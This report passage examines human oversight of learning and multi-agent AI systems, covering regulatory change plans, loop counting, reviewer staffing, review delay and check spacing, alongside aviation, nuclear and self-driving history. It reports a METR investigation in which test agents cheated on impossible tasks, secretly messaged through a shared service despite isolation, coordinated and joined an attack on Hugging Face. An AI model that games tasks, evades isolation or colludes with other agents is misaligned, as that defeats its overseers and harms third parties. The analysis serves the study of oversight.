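If a change follows the plan, the manufacturer can make it without applying again. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI-based medical software gives the example of a program that warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer could retrain the program to raise fewer false alarms if the approved plan covered that change. To advertise a newly found ability to predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the manufacturer would have to go back to the FDA, because the plan did not cover that claim.

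The EU's AI Act has a similar arrangement for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and medical devices. Under Article 43(4), a provider must repeat the conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn in use, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation at the first assessment. In many cases the provider does this assessment itself, so an independent official may never have approved the permitted changes.

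Article 15(4) covers the period between assessments. It requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. The bank's false fraud labels are a clear example of this kind of feedback loop, although the Act exempts financial fraud detection from the high-risk category for credit scoring. The article requires suitable countermeasures but does not require a person to approve each change. Article 14 separately covers human oversight during use.

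### Is the person who approved the range still in the loop?

Suppose a manager at the bank approves a plan for the hourly threshold. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the system may set the threshold anywhere from 0.90 to 0.97, moving it by at most 0.005 an hour. Within those limits, each hour's results determine the next hour's threshold without reaching the manager. This chain would stay closed if the manager were removed, so the manager is not a human node in the hourly loop. The manager belongs to a slower loop, in which the bank reviews the plan.

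If the system needs the manager's approval to lower the threshold below 0.90, the edge of the range, the manager is in the loop for that change. If the manager also receives the hourly figures and can freeze the threshold, the manager is on the loop for changes within the range. A manager who signs the plan and never looks at it again is out of the loop for every change the plan allows.

Approval in advance provides better accountability. The bank can name the manager before anything goes wrong, and the manager can explain why the limits were reasonable and could have made them narrower. This makes the manager accountable for the range, but it doesn't meet the strong requirement.

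A range that limits only the threshold may not protect customers when the model changes. Suppose the weekly retraining produces a model that gives slightly higher scores to everyone. A threshold of 0.95 is still within the plan, but it might now block 20,000 payments a day instead of 5,000. The same threshold has a different effect, as the X-15's gain did when the aircraft fell into denser air. The bank would do better to limit results as well, for example by freezing the threshold if the system blocks more than 8,000 payments in a day or if the telephone audit finds more than 35% of blocks mistaken. The manager's approval of the range should also expire when a new model arrives.

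Small permitted steps can add up, too. At 0.005 an hour, the threshold can move from one end of its range to the other in 14 hours, so a manager who reviews it on Mondays could find that it has been at the limit for most of the week. Li and colleagues offer a way to space such reviews. If each step is correct with probability at least *p*, given that the earlier ones were, then *L* steps in a row are all correct with probability at least *p*^*L*. To keep that figure at or above a target *τ*, the largest permissible number of steps between checks is

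*L** = ⌊ln *τ* ÷ ln *p*⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. If 99.9% of hourly changes are sound and the bank wants a 95% chance that every change between two reviews is sound, *L** is 51, so the manager has to review the threshold about every two days. If only 99% are sound, *L** falls to five hours. The bank would have to estimate *p* from audits, and a guess that is slightly too high makes the schedule much too relaxed.

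The bank can avoid this compromise for the weekly retraining by making every release wait for the manager's signature. There are only 52 decisions a year, and last week's model can keep running while the manager considers the new one. To inform each decision, staff could show the manager how both models perform on the audited payments, along with a random sample of payments on which the models disagree. The manager should also be able to send the model back with different data or a different objective.

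The bank could also require approval for every new threshold, or 8,760 approvals a year. But most of the changes would be small and correct, and reviewers who see a long run of safe requests tend to stop reading them. The range is probably the better safeguard for that loop, even though it breaks the strong requirement. The bank would still have to decide what the system does if thefts are rising at three in the morning and the threshold is already at 0.90. Waiting for the manager to wake up would let some thefts through, but the limit has no effect if the system can lower the threshold anyway.

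## How many people the requirement needs as loops multiply

The bank can list the four feedback loops of its fraud system in a table. Loops are harder to list for an organisation that runs many AI agents, because the agents may also affect one another. If one agent's message changes what a second agent writes, and the reply changes what the first does next, the two form a loop that needs an accountable person under the strong requirement. The counts and staffing figures below are this report's own calculations from stated assumptions, unless a source is cited.

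### Counting the loops

Suppose each agent is a point on a diagram, with an arrow from one agent to another if the first can send messages to the second. A loop is a route that follows the arrows back to its starting point without visiting any other agent twice. Two agents that write to each other form one loop. Three agents that all write to each other form five loops, one for each of the three pairs and two that pass through all three agents, one in each direction. Four agents that all write to each other form 20 loops, of which six connect two agents, eight connect three and six connect all four.

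For *n* agents that all write to each other, the number of loops containing exactly *k* agents is

*n*! ÷ (*k* × (*n* − *k*)!)

where *n*! means *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1. There are *n*! ÷ (*n* − *k*)! ways to list *k* of the agents in order, and each loop appears *k* times among these lists, once for each agent it could start from. Adding the results for every *k* from 2 to *n* gives the total. Five agents form 84 loops, and ten form 1,112,073.

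### Where people have to stand

One person covers every loop that passes through their position, so covering a million loops doesn't take a million people. The person can be placed at an agent, where nothing the agent receives affects what it sends until the person has acted, or on a one-way link, where the person approves every message sent along it.

If four agents all write to each other, three of them need a person, because any two agents without one could write back and forth unsupervised. If people are placed on the links between agents instead, six of the twelve one-way links need a person. Each of the six pairs of agents forms its own loop of two links, and no two pairs share a link, so five people would leave at least one pair uncovered. Six are enough if the designer ranks the agents and puts a person on every link that goes up the ranking. The links without a person then all go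 down, so a message can't return to the agent it started from without passing a person.

The arrangement of the links matters more than the number of agents, as the figures for ten agents show.

| Arrangement of ten agents | Loops between agents | Fewest agents that need a person | Fewest links that need a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: each writes only to the next | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring: a chain whose last agent writes to the first | 1 | 1 | 1 |
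| Star: a central agent exchanges messages with the other nine | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Every agent writes to every other | 1,112,073 | 9 | 45 |

In a star, one person at the hub covers every loop between agents, so an organisation could meet this part of the requirement by making agents communicate only through a hub. But the hub may be too busy for one person. If each of the nine outer agents sends it a message every ten minutes, and each message takes two minutes to check, an hour of messages takes 108 minutes to review, and the hub needs at least two people.

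A person at the hub also can't cover loops that stay within another agent. An agent that saves notes and reads them in later jobs forms a loop by itself, and only a person at that agent can cover it. If all ten agents keep their own notes, both the star and the chain need people at all ten. Without those notes, the star needs people at only one agent and the chain needs nobody. Each agent also has its own deciding loop, even if it keeps no notes and never contacts another agent. The organisation could route all its agents' commands through a shared gateway and put people there, but those people would have to handle every command.

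Finding the fewest agents that need a person is known as the feedback vertex set problem. Richard Karp proved in 1972 that deciding whether a given number of agents is enough is NP-complete. A computer can easily check a proposed set of agents by removing them from the diagram and looking for any remaining loops, but nobody knows a method that finds the smallest set quickly in every network. For ten agents, a computer can try all 1,024 combinations. For 50 agents there are about 1.1 quadrillion, though better methods don't have to try them all.

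Meeting the requirement doesn't depend on finding the smallest set of agents at which to place people, since any set that breaks every loop will do. Karp (2010), in *Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems*, a reprint of his 1972 paper with a new introduction, notes that rules of thumb often find near-optimal answers to such problems, and calls their success a mystery. A proposed number can also be quickly checked for being too low. If a diagram contains five loops and no two of them share an agent, people have to sit at five or more agents.

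### From positions to staff

The number of positions is a poor guide to how many people an organisation has to employ. One person may be able to fill several positions that involve little work, while a single busy position may need thousands of people.

Suppose a reviewer at the bank spends three minutes on each payment and can review for six hours a day. The 5,000 blocked payments take 250 hours, so the bank needs 42 reviewers each day. The strong requirement covers all 1,000,000 payments, which take 50,000 hours and need 8,334 reviewers. If payments must be reviewed every day of the year and each reviewer works 220 days, the bank has to employ 70 people to review the blocked payments and about 13,800 to review everything.

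These are minimum figures, because they assume work arrives evenly and every case takes the average time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper about limiting how much AI output reaches reviewers, warns that the number of submissions is a poor measure of workload. A patent application with three claims and ten pages takes far less work than one with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references. Similarly, the analyst may clear one payment by recognising a regular purchase and need 20 minutes on the phone for another.

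A system's accuracy doesn't reliably predict how many reviewers it needs either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. That is 960 more reviews per 10,000 cases for the first system.

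If the bank hires too few people, it may still appear to meet the requirement. Ten reviewers have 3,600 minutes a day in total, so they can decide on all 5,000 blocked payments if they spend 43 seconds on each, and the log would contain a named person's decision for every payment. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that review becomes nominal in this way when the amount of material keeps exceeding what reviewers can handle, particularly if more is easy to produce. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls a similar problem "oversight saturation" and notes that it can exist long before a visible failure. Both papers rely mainly on reasoning here, but the bank could check for the problem directly by comparing the time each review needs with the time reviewers have.

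### How many agents one person can serve

An agent that works alone for a while and then waits for a person needs only part of that person's time. If it runs for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, its whole cycle lasts 12 minutes. One person can serve at most

(10 + 2) ÷ 2 = 6 agents

and only if the agents take turns perfectly. While the person deals with one, the other five are running. If two agents stop at the same moment, one has to wait.

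If each person oversaw six agents, the 30,000 or so agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform would need 5,000 people on duty at a time. If each reviewer worked six hours a day, 220 days a year, the company would have to employ about 33,200 of them to cover every hour of the year, which is more than one reviewer per agent.

The ten-minute run is a compromise, because an agent may make many decisions in that time. The table compares several rules for what people should review, using the Anthropic figures that Mint reported. It assumes six hours of review a day and 21 working days in the month.

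| What people review | Amount | Assumed time for each | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 1 billion a month | 10 seconds | About 22,000 |
| Every transcript the company's monitoring flags | 100,000 a week | 10 minutes | 556 |
| Every decision the automated monitor blocks | About 21,000 a month | 3 minutes | 9 |
| The most urgent transcripts | 50 a week | 10 minutes | 1, for about eight hours a week |

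The strong requirement calls for the first of these rules, and Anthropic follows the last. The times are guesses, and ten seconds is probably too short to judge most actions, but changing the times by a factor of five would not close the gap.

Emre Kazim, in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It's time for AI to oversee AI* (2026), concludes from numbers like these that people should stop reviewing individual decisions and instead set the rules and thresholds, while separate AI systems do the monitoring. Kazim runs an AI governance company, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but his point about volume is sound. If each review took three minutes, a fraud system that handles a million transactions an hour would need 50,000 reviewers working at once. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) agrees that agents exceed the "span of control" of the person legally responsible for them,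 and that the problem is worst when one person answers for many agents. But it warns that AI monitors face the same risks as the agents they watch, and that monitoring can identify a problem without preventing it.

An organisation with 100 reviewers could instead run no more than 600 of these agents. *Flow-by-Flow* proposes this kind of remedy, limiting the flow into review so that it never exceeds capacity. Under such a limit, the strong requirement caps how much AI an organisation can use. A company can decide how many agents to start, but the bank can't easily limit card payments, because it can't ask honest customers to make fewer purchases.

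### Delay

Hiring more people shortens the queue but doesn't make any one review faster. If a person takes ten minutes to approve each step, a task of 100 steps waits nearly 17 hours for approval, no matter how many reviewers the company employs.

For a coding agent, the delay may be the only drawback of waiting for a person, since the folder it is set to delete will probably be the same ten minutes later. Delay is more serious when conditions change during the wait, because the person then corrects a situation that no longer exists.

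Suppose the fraud system has been blocking 100 more payments an hour than the bank intends. Every hour, staff change the threshold by enough to cancel the whole error in their latest figures. The table shows the error in later hours. A negative number means the system blocks too few payments.

| Age of the figures | Start | 1 h | 2 h | 3 h | 4 h | 5 h | 6 h | 7 h | 8 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
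| Current | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One hour old | 100 | 0 | −100 | −100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| Two hours old | 100 | 0 | −100 | −200 | −200 | −100 | 100 | 300 | 400 |

With current figures, a single correction removes the error. With figures an hour old, staff correct the error again after it has gone, and the threshold swings back and forth indefinitely. With figures two hours old, the swings grow, and after eight hours the error is four times its original size. The staff follow the same rule and calculate correctly in every case.

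Engineers describe the continuous version of this loop with two numbers. The gain *K* is how strongly the loop corrects an error, as a fraction of the error per unit of time. The delay *T* is the age of the information it uses. If *x*(*t*) is the error at time *t*, then

rate of change of *x* at time *t* = −*K* × *x*(*t* − *T*)

The loop is stable, meaning that errors die out, only if *KT* is below π/2, or about 1.57. The limit follows from the borderline case, in which the error swings steadily without growing or shrinking:

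1. Write the steady swing as *x*(*t*) = cos(*ωt*), where *ω* sets how fast it swings. Its rate of change is −*ω* sin(*ωt*).
2. The correction is −*K* cos(*ωt* − *ωT*). It has to equal the rate of change at every moment.
3. The shortest delay that allows this is a quarter of a full swing, *ωT* = π/2, because cos(*ωt* − π/2) is the same as sin(*ωt*). *K* then has to equal *ω*.
4. So at the borderline, *KT* = *ωT* = π/2.

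If an alert person takes 0.3 seconds to respond to a simple signal, the gain can reach about 5.2 per second before the loop becomes unstable. A ten-minute review lowers that limit by a factor of 2,000, to about 0.16 per minute. At the lower limit, the error swings back and forth once every 40 minutes.

A slow reviewer can keep the loop stable by making small corrections, but then errors last longer. Delays add up around a loop, so if a message passes three people who each take ten minutes, the delay is 30 minutes and the highest safe gain falls to a third of its value for one person. Putting people at three of four agents can therefore cover every loop but leave some loops too slow to correct errors in time.

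Some errors grow on their own, as when thieves share a method that works. If such an error doubles in less than about 0.69 times the loop's delay, correcting in proportion to the last measured error can't contain it without causing larger swings, however strong the correction. With a ten-minute review, this applies to any error that doubles in under about seven minutes. A person who can predict the growth may do better than proportional correction, and an automatic block can hold payments while the person thinks.

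*Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) makes the broader argument that governance fails when machines act faster than institutions can respond, citing the mathematician Norbert Wiener's work on how lag weakens control. The paper is conceptual and doesn't say how much delay is too much. The limit depends on the loop, since a ten-minute review is far too slow for steering a car but fast enough for a model that the bank retrains weekly.

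Organisations could at least measure their review delays. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&amp;D work* reports that Anthropic has proposed tracking how much agent activity it monitors, how often it flags a problem, and how long review takes. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic's automated monitor usually checks an action within seconds. A person approving the same action would rarely be that fast.

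### How far apart checks can be

If people can't check every step, they have to choose which steps to check. They can't avoid this by certifying every agent before it starts. Li and colleagues prove that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it will keep its goal forever, even given the system's description. Their proof uses a system that simulates another program and changes its own goal if that program ever stops. Predicting the change would mean predicting whether the program stops, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can do that for every program. A particular system may still be simple enough to certify, and a computer can check the systems in the proof over any fixed number of steps by simulating them. But for AI agents in general, some checks have to happen while they run.

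The formula used earlier to schedule reviews of the bank's threshold also applies to an agent's work. Li and colleagues divide a task into units, such as one round in which a coding agent edits a program, tests it and tries again. With *p* as the reliability of each unit and *τ* as the target, as before, a stretch of *L* units between checks has to satisfy

*p*^*L* ≥ *τ*

Taking logarithms gives *L* × ln *p* ≥ ln *τ*. Because *p* is less than 1, ln *p* is negative, so dividing by it reverses the inequality:

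*L* ≤ ln *τ* ÷ ln *p*

The spacing *L** is the largest whole number that satisfies this. At *p* = 0.95 and *τ* = 0.5, the division gives 13.5, so a person has to check every 13 units. At *p* = 0.99, the spacing is 68 units.

A target of 0.5 is lenient, since it allows up to an even chance that the reviewer will find something wrong. With *τ* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.95, the spacing falls to two. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 AI systems in use, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. Ten is close to 13, but those steps may be much smaller or larger than Li and colleagues' units, and nothing suggests that the systems' developers used the formula.

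Greater reliability sharply reduces the number of people needed. Suppose each unit of work takes a minute and each check takes two. With checks every 13 units, one person can serve seven agents, so 30,000 agents need 4,286 people on duty. With checks every 68 units, one person can serve 35 agents, and the number falls to 858. In practice the saving would be smaller, because 68 units take longer to check than 13.

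The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The stretch of work starts in a correct state.
- The figure for *p* holds throughout the task and in every situation the agent may meet. An agent that becomes less reliable as a task goes on needs closer checks.
- Getting every unit right is enough for the task to succeed.
- A unit counts as correct only if it has caused no irreversible harm. Deleting a database is an error even if the agent later restores part of it.

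The units don't have to be independent, because *p* describes each unit's reliability after a run of correct ones. Li and colleagues stress that each organisation has to measure *p* for its own system. Scheduled checks don't replace checks before irreversible actions, so a deletion at unit 5 needs approval even if the next scheduled check is at unit 13.

Checks can fail too. Suppose a check never spoils correct work, and repairs incorrect work with probability at least *q*, provided that the earlier checks succeeded. The work is then correct after a check with probability at least *p*^*L* + (1 − *p*^*L*)*q*. The risk *R* that at least one of *k* checks leaves an error in place is therefore limited by

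*R* ≤ 1 − [*p*^*L* + (1 − *p*^*L*)*q*]^*k*

Li and colleagues give the example of a 100-unit task with eight checks, one every 13 units and one at the end. With *p* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.99, the risk is at most 3.83%. If checks are imperfect, this limit rises towards 100% as the task gets longer.

The result depends heavily on *q*, and 99% is hard for a person to reach. If *q* is 90%, the limit in the same example is about 33%. If *q* is 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that testers refused in Anthropic's study, the limit is about 99%, which guarantees almost nothing. Those testers were judging single commands in a different kind of task, so their figure can't simply be used as *q*, but an organisation that has never measured its reviewers has no basis for assuming 99% either.

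Li and colleagues also calculate a limit of 0.994% for one check at the very end. This isn't directly comparable with the 3.83% limit for eight checks, which includes any failed check along the way, even if someone repairs the error later. The 0.994% limit assumes that a reviewer at the end can still repair 99% of faulty results, although the fault may have spread through 100 units of work. Li and colleagues say that these limits can't show which schedule works better in practice.

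If each unit completes a cycle, neither schedule would meet the strong requirement. With a check every 13 units, 12 of every 13 cycles close without a person.

### Loops nobody drew

All these calculations start from a diagram, and a missing arrow can make the diagram badly wrong. Suppose ten agents stand in a line and each can write to every agent further along. There are 45 links but no loops, so no person is needed between the agents. Letting the last agent write to the first adds one link but creates 256 loops, because a message can reach the last agent through any combination of the eight in between. One person on the new link would cover all of them, but only if the organisation knows the link exists.

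AI systems can also affect each other through customers. The bank might have a second AI system that lowers the credit limits of people who spend less. When the fraud system blocks a customer's purchases, the customer's spending falls and the second system lowers the limit. The next ordinary purchase uses a larger share of that limit, so the fraud system scores it as riskier and is more likely to block it. Even if each system has a conscientious manager, neither manager's diagram would show the loop. Li and colleagues note that checking each component can't replace checking the whole system, because interactions can cause failures that no component shows by itself.

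In July 2026, AI agents found a way to communicate during a test of their cyber skills, although their developer, OpenAI, had meant to keep them fully isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), many of them had received unintentionally impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. Some noticed traces of other agents in a shared software service and began using it as a message board. In about five days, roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

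OpenAI's intended diagram had no arrows between these agents, so the requirement didn't call for a person between them. Once the board existed, any agent that used it could affect any other. Covering those loops at the agents would have taken people at 1,199 of the 1,200. A person at the board, like the person at the hub of a star, could have covered every loop that passed through it, but not loops through the other, less important channels the agents also used.

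The links between agents changed as they worked, so a diagram drawn on the first evening would soon have been out of date. One agent became a coordinator and, by METR's estimate, sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. METR sampled the work of 30 agents at random, and nine of them had received tasks from the coordinator, directly or through others.

Reading the messages afterwards was also too much for the people involved. At 30 seconds each, reading 70,000 messages and files would take one person 583 hours, or 97 days at six hours a day. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They also had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine, and a small part of the agents' communication was missing from their data. METR says the amount of data forced the investigators to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often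 unreliable.

An organisation can look for missing arrows by testing whether agents that should be separate can affect one another. For example, it could give one agent a harmless made-up phrase and search the other agents' inputs for it. Finding the phrase would show a link, but not finding it wouldn't rule out a link that the test didn't trigger. Mint reports that Anthropic designed its monitoring partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, but this doesn't show how often the monitoring succeeds.

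## How requirements for a human operator were weakened in automation

Delay and staffing costs led several industries to loosen requirements for a human operator long before anyone ran thousands of AI agents. Reactor protection and collision avoidance relied on machines because people often couldn't respond in time. Manufacturers and airlines cited lower costs and good safety records to justify loosening the requirements for airliner cockpits. In test cars, air defence and share trading, a person still formally had the job but had too little time or information to do it.

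Most of these systems followed fixed rules and did not learn, so they are better evidence about people and automation in general than about AI.

### Shutting down a nuclear reactor

An operator shutting down a reactor by hand has to notice a fault, understand it and act, but some faults can damage the fuel within seconds. Designers have therefore never relied on the operator alone. Even the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, had a safety rod that would drop automatically if the radiation passed a set level.

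In a modern reactor, the protection system compares measurements such as power, pressure and coolant flow with fixed limits. Several independent sensors usually take each measurement. When enough of them (often two out of four) show that a limit has been crossed, the system releases the control rods, which stop the chain reaction within seconds. A single faulty sensor therefore cannot cause or prevent a shutdown. US regulations have required automatic protection of this kind since 1971.

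Regulators also limit how far a design may depend on people just after an accident begins. In Britain and Germany, designers generally have to show that the plant stays safe even if the operators do nothing for the first 30 minutes. Engineers call this giving no credit to operator action. Operators may still act during that half hour, but designers can't count on it in the safety case.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows why such rules exist. The reactor shut down automatically within about eight seconds of the first fault, and emergency cooling pumps started automatically about two minutes later. But a relief valve had stuck open, and coolant was escaping through it. A light in the control room showed only that the system had signaled the valve to close. The operators thought the system held too much water, so they cut the emergency flow, and about half of the core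 melted. A presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

US regulators responded by giving operators better information and support, as well as improving the machinery. They required a direct indication of whether such valves were open and a technical adviser on every shift. The automatic shutdown had worked, as it has in thousands of other cases.

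### Obeying the collision-avoidance device

Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft apart. As a last defence, airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and, if a collision looks likely within seconds, issues an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate their instructions so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

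On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working two positions alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS) issued an instruction to climb, while the Boeing's issued one to descend. The Tupolev's pilots obeyed the controller instead of their TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on board died, according to FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

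The rules gave the Tupolev's crew little help. Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* notes that US regulations already told pilots to follow TCAS in such a conflict, but the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets aviation standards, did not address the question. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the German investigators, the BFU, found ICAO's rules ambiguous and said national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently. There had also been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board nearly collided after a trainee controller gave one of them an instruction that conflicted with its TCAS. The pilots avoided a collision because they saw each other.

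The BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow the device whatever the controller said. FlightGlobal quotes its reasoning that the only response the system allows to an advisory is to follow it. The coordination fails if either crew does something else, however sensible that looks from one cockpit. The controller also lacked vital information because the device didn't report its advice to the ground. FlightGlobal reports that the BFU recommended sending the advice to controllers automatically, improving staffing, and adding a back-up way to reach neighbouring control centres that didn't depend on the telephone links.

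ICAO changed its rules so that the collision-avoidance device takes precedence over air traffic controllers. MiGFlug's blog post *Überlingen* dates the change to November 2003. In most aircraft, pilots still fly the manoeuvre, but they carry out the machines' decision unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Controllers must not try to change the aircraft's path once a pilot reports an advisory. Airbus has since developed an autopilot mode that flies the manoeuvre.

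The case for the new rule is strong because the BFU found that the collision would not have happened if both crews had obeyed their devices. But the device depends on working transponders. In 2006, an airliner and a business jet collided over Brazil while the jet's transponder was not transmitting, so neither crew got a warning. All 154 people on the airliner died. Because the rule made pilots follow the device more reliably, it also became more important that the device has the information it needs.

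### The third crew member

The argument for smaller airliner crews was about workload, not the flight engineer's speed. From the late 1940s, US rules required a flight engineer on airliners above 80,000 pounds. This third crew member managed the fuel, electrical, hydraulic and pressurisation systems from a separate panel. In the mid-1960s, the regulator replaced the weight rule with an assessment of the crew's workload on each aircraft, which allowed manufacturers to design smaller jets for two pilots. Pilots' unions objected, and some airlines kept a third crew member.

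The dispute peaked when manufacturers planned larger two-pilot aircraft, including the Boeing 757 and 767. President Reagan appointed a task force, which reported in July 1981 that two pilots could fly the new aircraft safely and that safety did not justify requiring a third crew member. It considered workload evidence and the accident records of two-pilot jets already in service. Automatic systems in the new aircraft would do much of the engineer's monitoring and alert the pilots to faults.

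Two-pilot crews became standard over the following decades, while fatal accidents per flight fell substantially, so removing the flight engineer is unlikely to have caused a large increase in accidents. The decline doesn't show that the change made flying safer, because engines, navigation, training and ground-warning systems improved over the same period.

An average accident rate can fail to reflect the value of an extra person in a rare emergency, and that value is hard to measure when no one has planned for the emergency. In 1989, a United Airlines DC-10 lost all its hydraulic systems over Iowa, a failure no one had planned for. An off-duty instructor travelling as a passenger came to the cockpit and worked the throttles to steer the aircraft while the three crew members did everything else. The aircraft broke up on landing, but 184 of the 296 people on board survived.

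US airline flights must still have at least two pilots, so the 1981 decision left one pilot to check the other. The regulator also continued to assess the workload of each new design. The current proposals would remove the second pilot's check for hours at a time.

### One pilot in cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one pilot flies the cruise alone while the other sleeps. Long flights now carry extra pilots so that crew members can take turns resting, and the proposal aims to reduce the number needed. The manufacturers argued that cockpits are already highly automated and that more automation could support a lone pilot. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, began work on possible rules, on the condition that safety would be at least as good.

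Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, examined the idea for EASA. The project drew on interviews, a survey and experiments in two flight simulators, with solo periods planned to last about 150 minutes. It concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated", for several practical reasons:

- Incapacitation. One study suggested that a second pilot takes 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague is incapacitated. The available sensors are less accurate than a colleague, particularly when the problem is partial or subtle. A colleague can also ask questions.
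- Sleep inertia. A person who has just woken may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes. In that time, an airliner flying at 900 km/h covers 525 km.
- Cross-checking. In one simulated flight, the pilot who was alone made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport. The crew corrected it only after the resting pilot came back and they went through the decision together.
- Physical needs. The average time between toilet breaks is a little over two hours, which is shorter than the planned solo period.

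Some of the procedures meant to solve these difficulties caused new ones. In the simulator, the resting pilot was not supposed to take part in decisions for 15 minutes after waking. Most participants found this hard to follow, and several thought it unrealistic, especially if the resting pilot was the captain. Such a rule can keep a sleepy pilot away from the controls, but in an emergency it may also leave the pilot who woke them without help.

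Rutten and colleagues could not judge how well some of the systems in development would work, because the manufacturers had not given them details. They therefore concluded that safety has not been shown to be equivalent, which is weaker than saying that one pilot could never be enough. They also expected no economic benefit unless regulators changed the limits on how long pilots may fly, since the industry would otherwise pay for new equipment and training with little return.

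EASA reached a similar conclusion in June 2025. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the agency wanted more research and new technology before it would recommend going further with either the cruise proposal or flights with a single pilot throughout.

Pilots already spend short periods alone. European rules allow a pilot to take a controlled rest of up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover, and either pilot may leave for the toilet. In March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings aircraft locked the cockpit door while the captain was out and crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people on board. EASA then recommended having two people in the cockpit at all times, but in 2016 it let airlines decide after assessing the risks. A second person protects against a deliberate act only if they are there and can respond, so longer solo periods would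 leave more time for such an act.

### The Uber test car

Uber's self-driving test cars originally carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over, while the other used a laptop to follow the car's path and record unusual events. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the company said a new tablet had made recording simpler and that the change let it run more cars.

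On 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator was watching a television programme on her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software kept changing its classification of her and each time discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was walking into the car's path. It did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

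Uber had programmed the car to suppress braking for one second at this point, without alerting the operator. The company worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, and it expected the operator to deal with real emergencies. When the second was over, the car could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The design did not allow it to brake hard just to make the impact less severe. A rough calculation suggests that braking at the permitted limit from the moment the car recognised the emergency could have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to under 20 mph, if the brakes had taken effect at once. The actual reduction would have been smaller because the software also limited how quickly braking could increase.

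The car also had a Volvo emergency-braking system, but Uber had disabled it while its own software was driving. This left the operator as the main protection against any hazard the software failed to handle.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But it also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and said Uber's poor safety culture contributed. Uber had a camera pointing at the operator in each car but rarely checked the recordings. When it did check, between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators who had broken its phone rules. Investigators found no sign that Uber had ever looked at this operator's recordings.

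Before Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car and installed a system that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. It also removed the one-second delay, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and changed how the software tracked pedestrians. In a simulation by Uber, the new software began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash, which suggests that the software changes alone would have been enough in this case.

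### Taxis without a driver

Other companies later removed the person from the car altogether. Arizona had already allowed this in an executive order of 1 March 2018, a few weeks before the Tempe crash. Companies could test cars with nobody inside if they stated in writing that the cars met certain conditions. One condition replaced the person who had been ready to take over: if its driving system failed, the car had to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop.

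Alphabet's Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020. Waymo researchers later compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian.

The comparison is encouraging but has limits. Waymo's own staff carried it out, and the estimates for human drivers depend on how many crashes go unreported. Americans die in crashes at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have about 0.7 fatal injuries in 56.7 million miles, too few for a useful comparison of deaths. The results apply only to Waymo's cars, in the areas and conditions where the company chose to operate.

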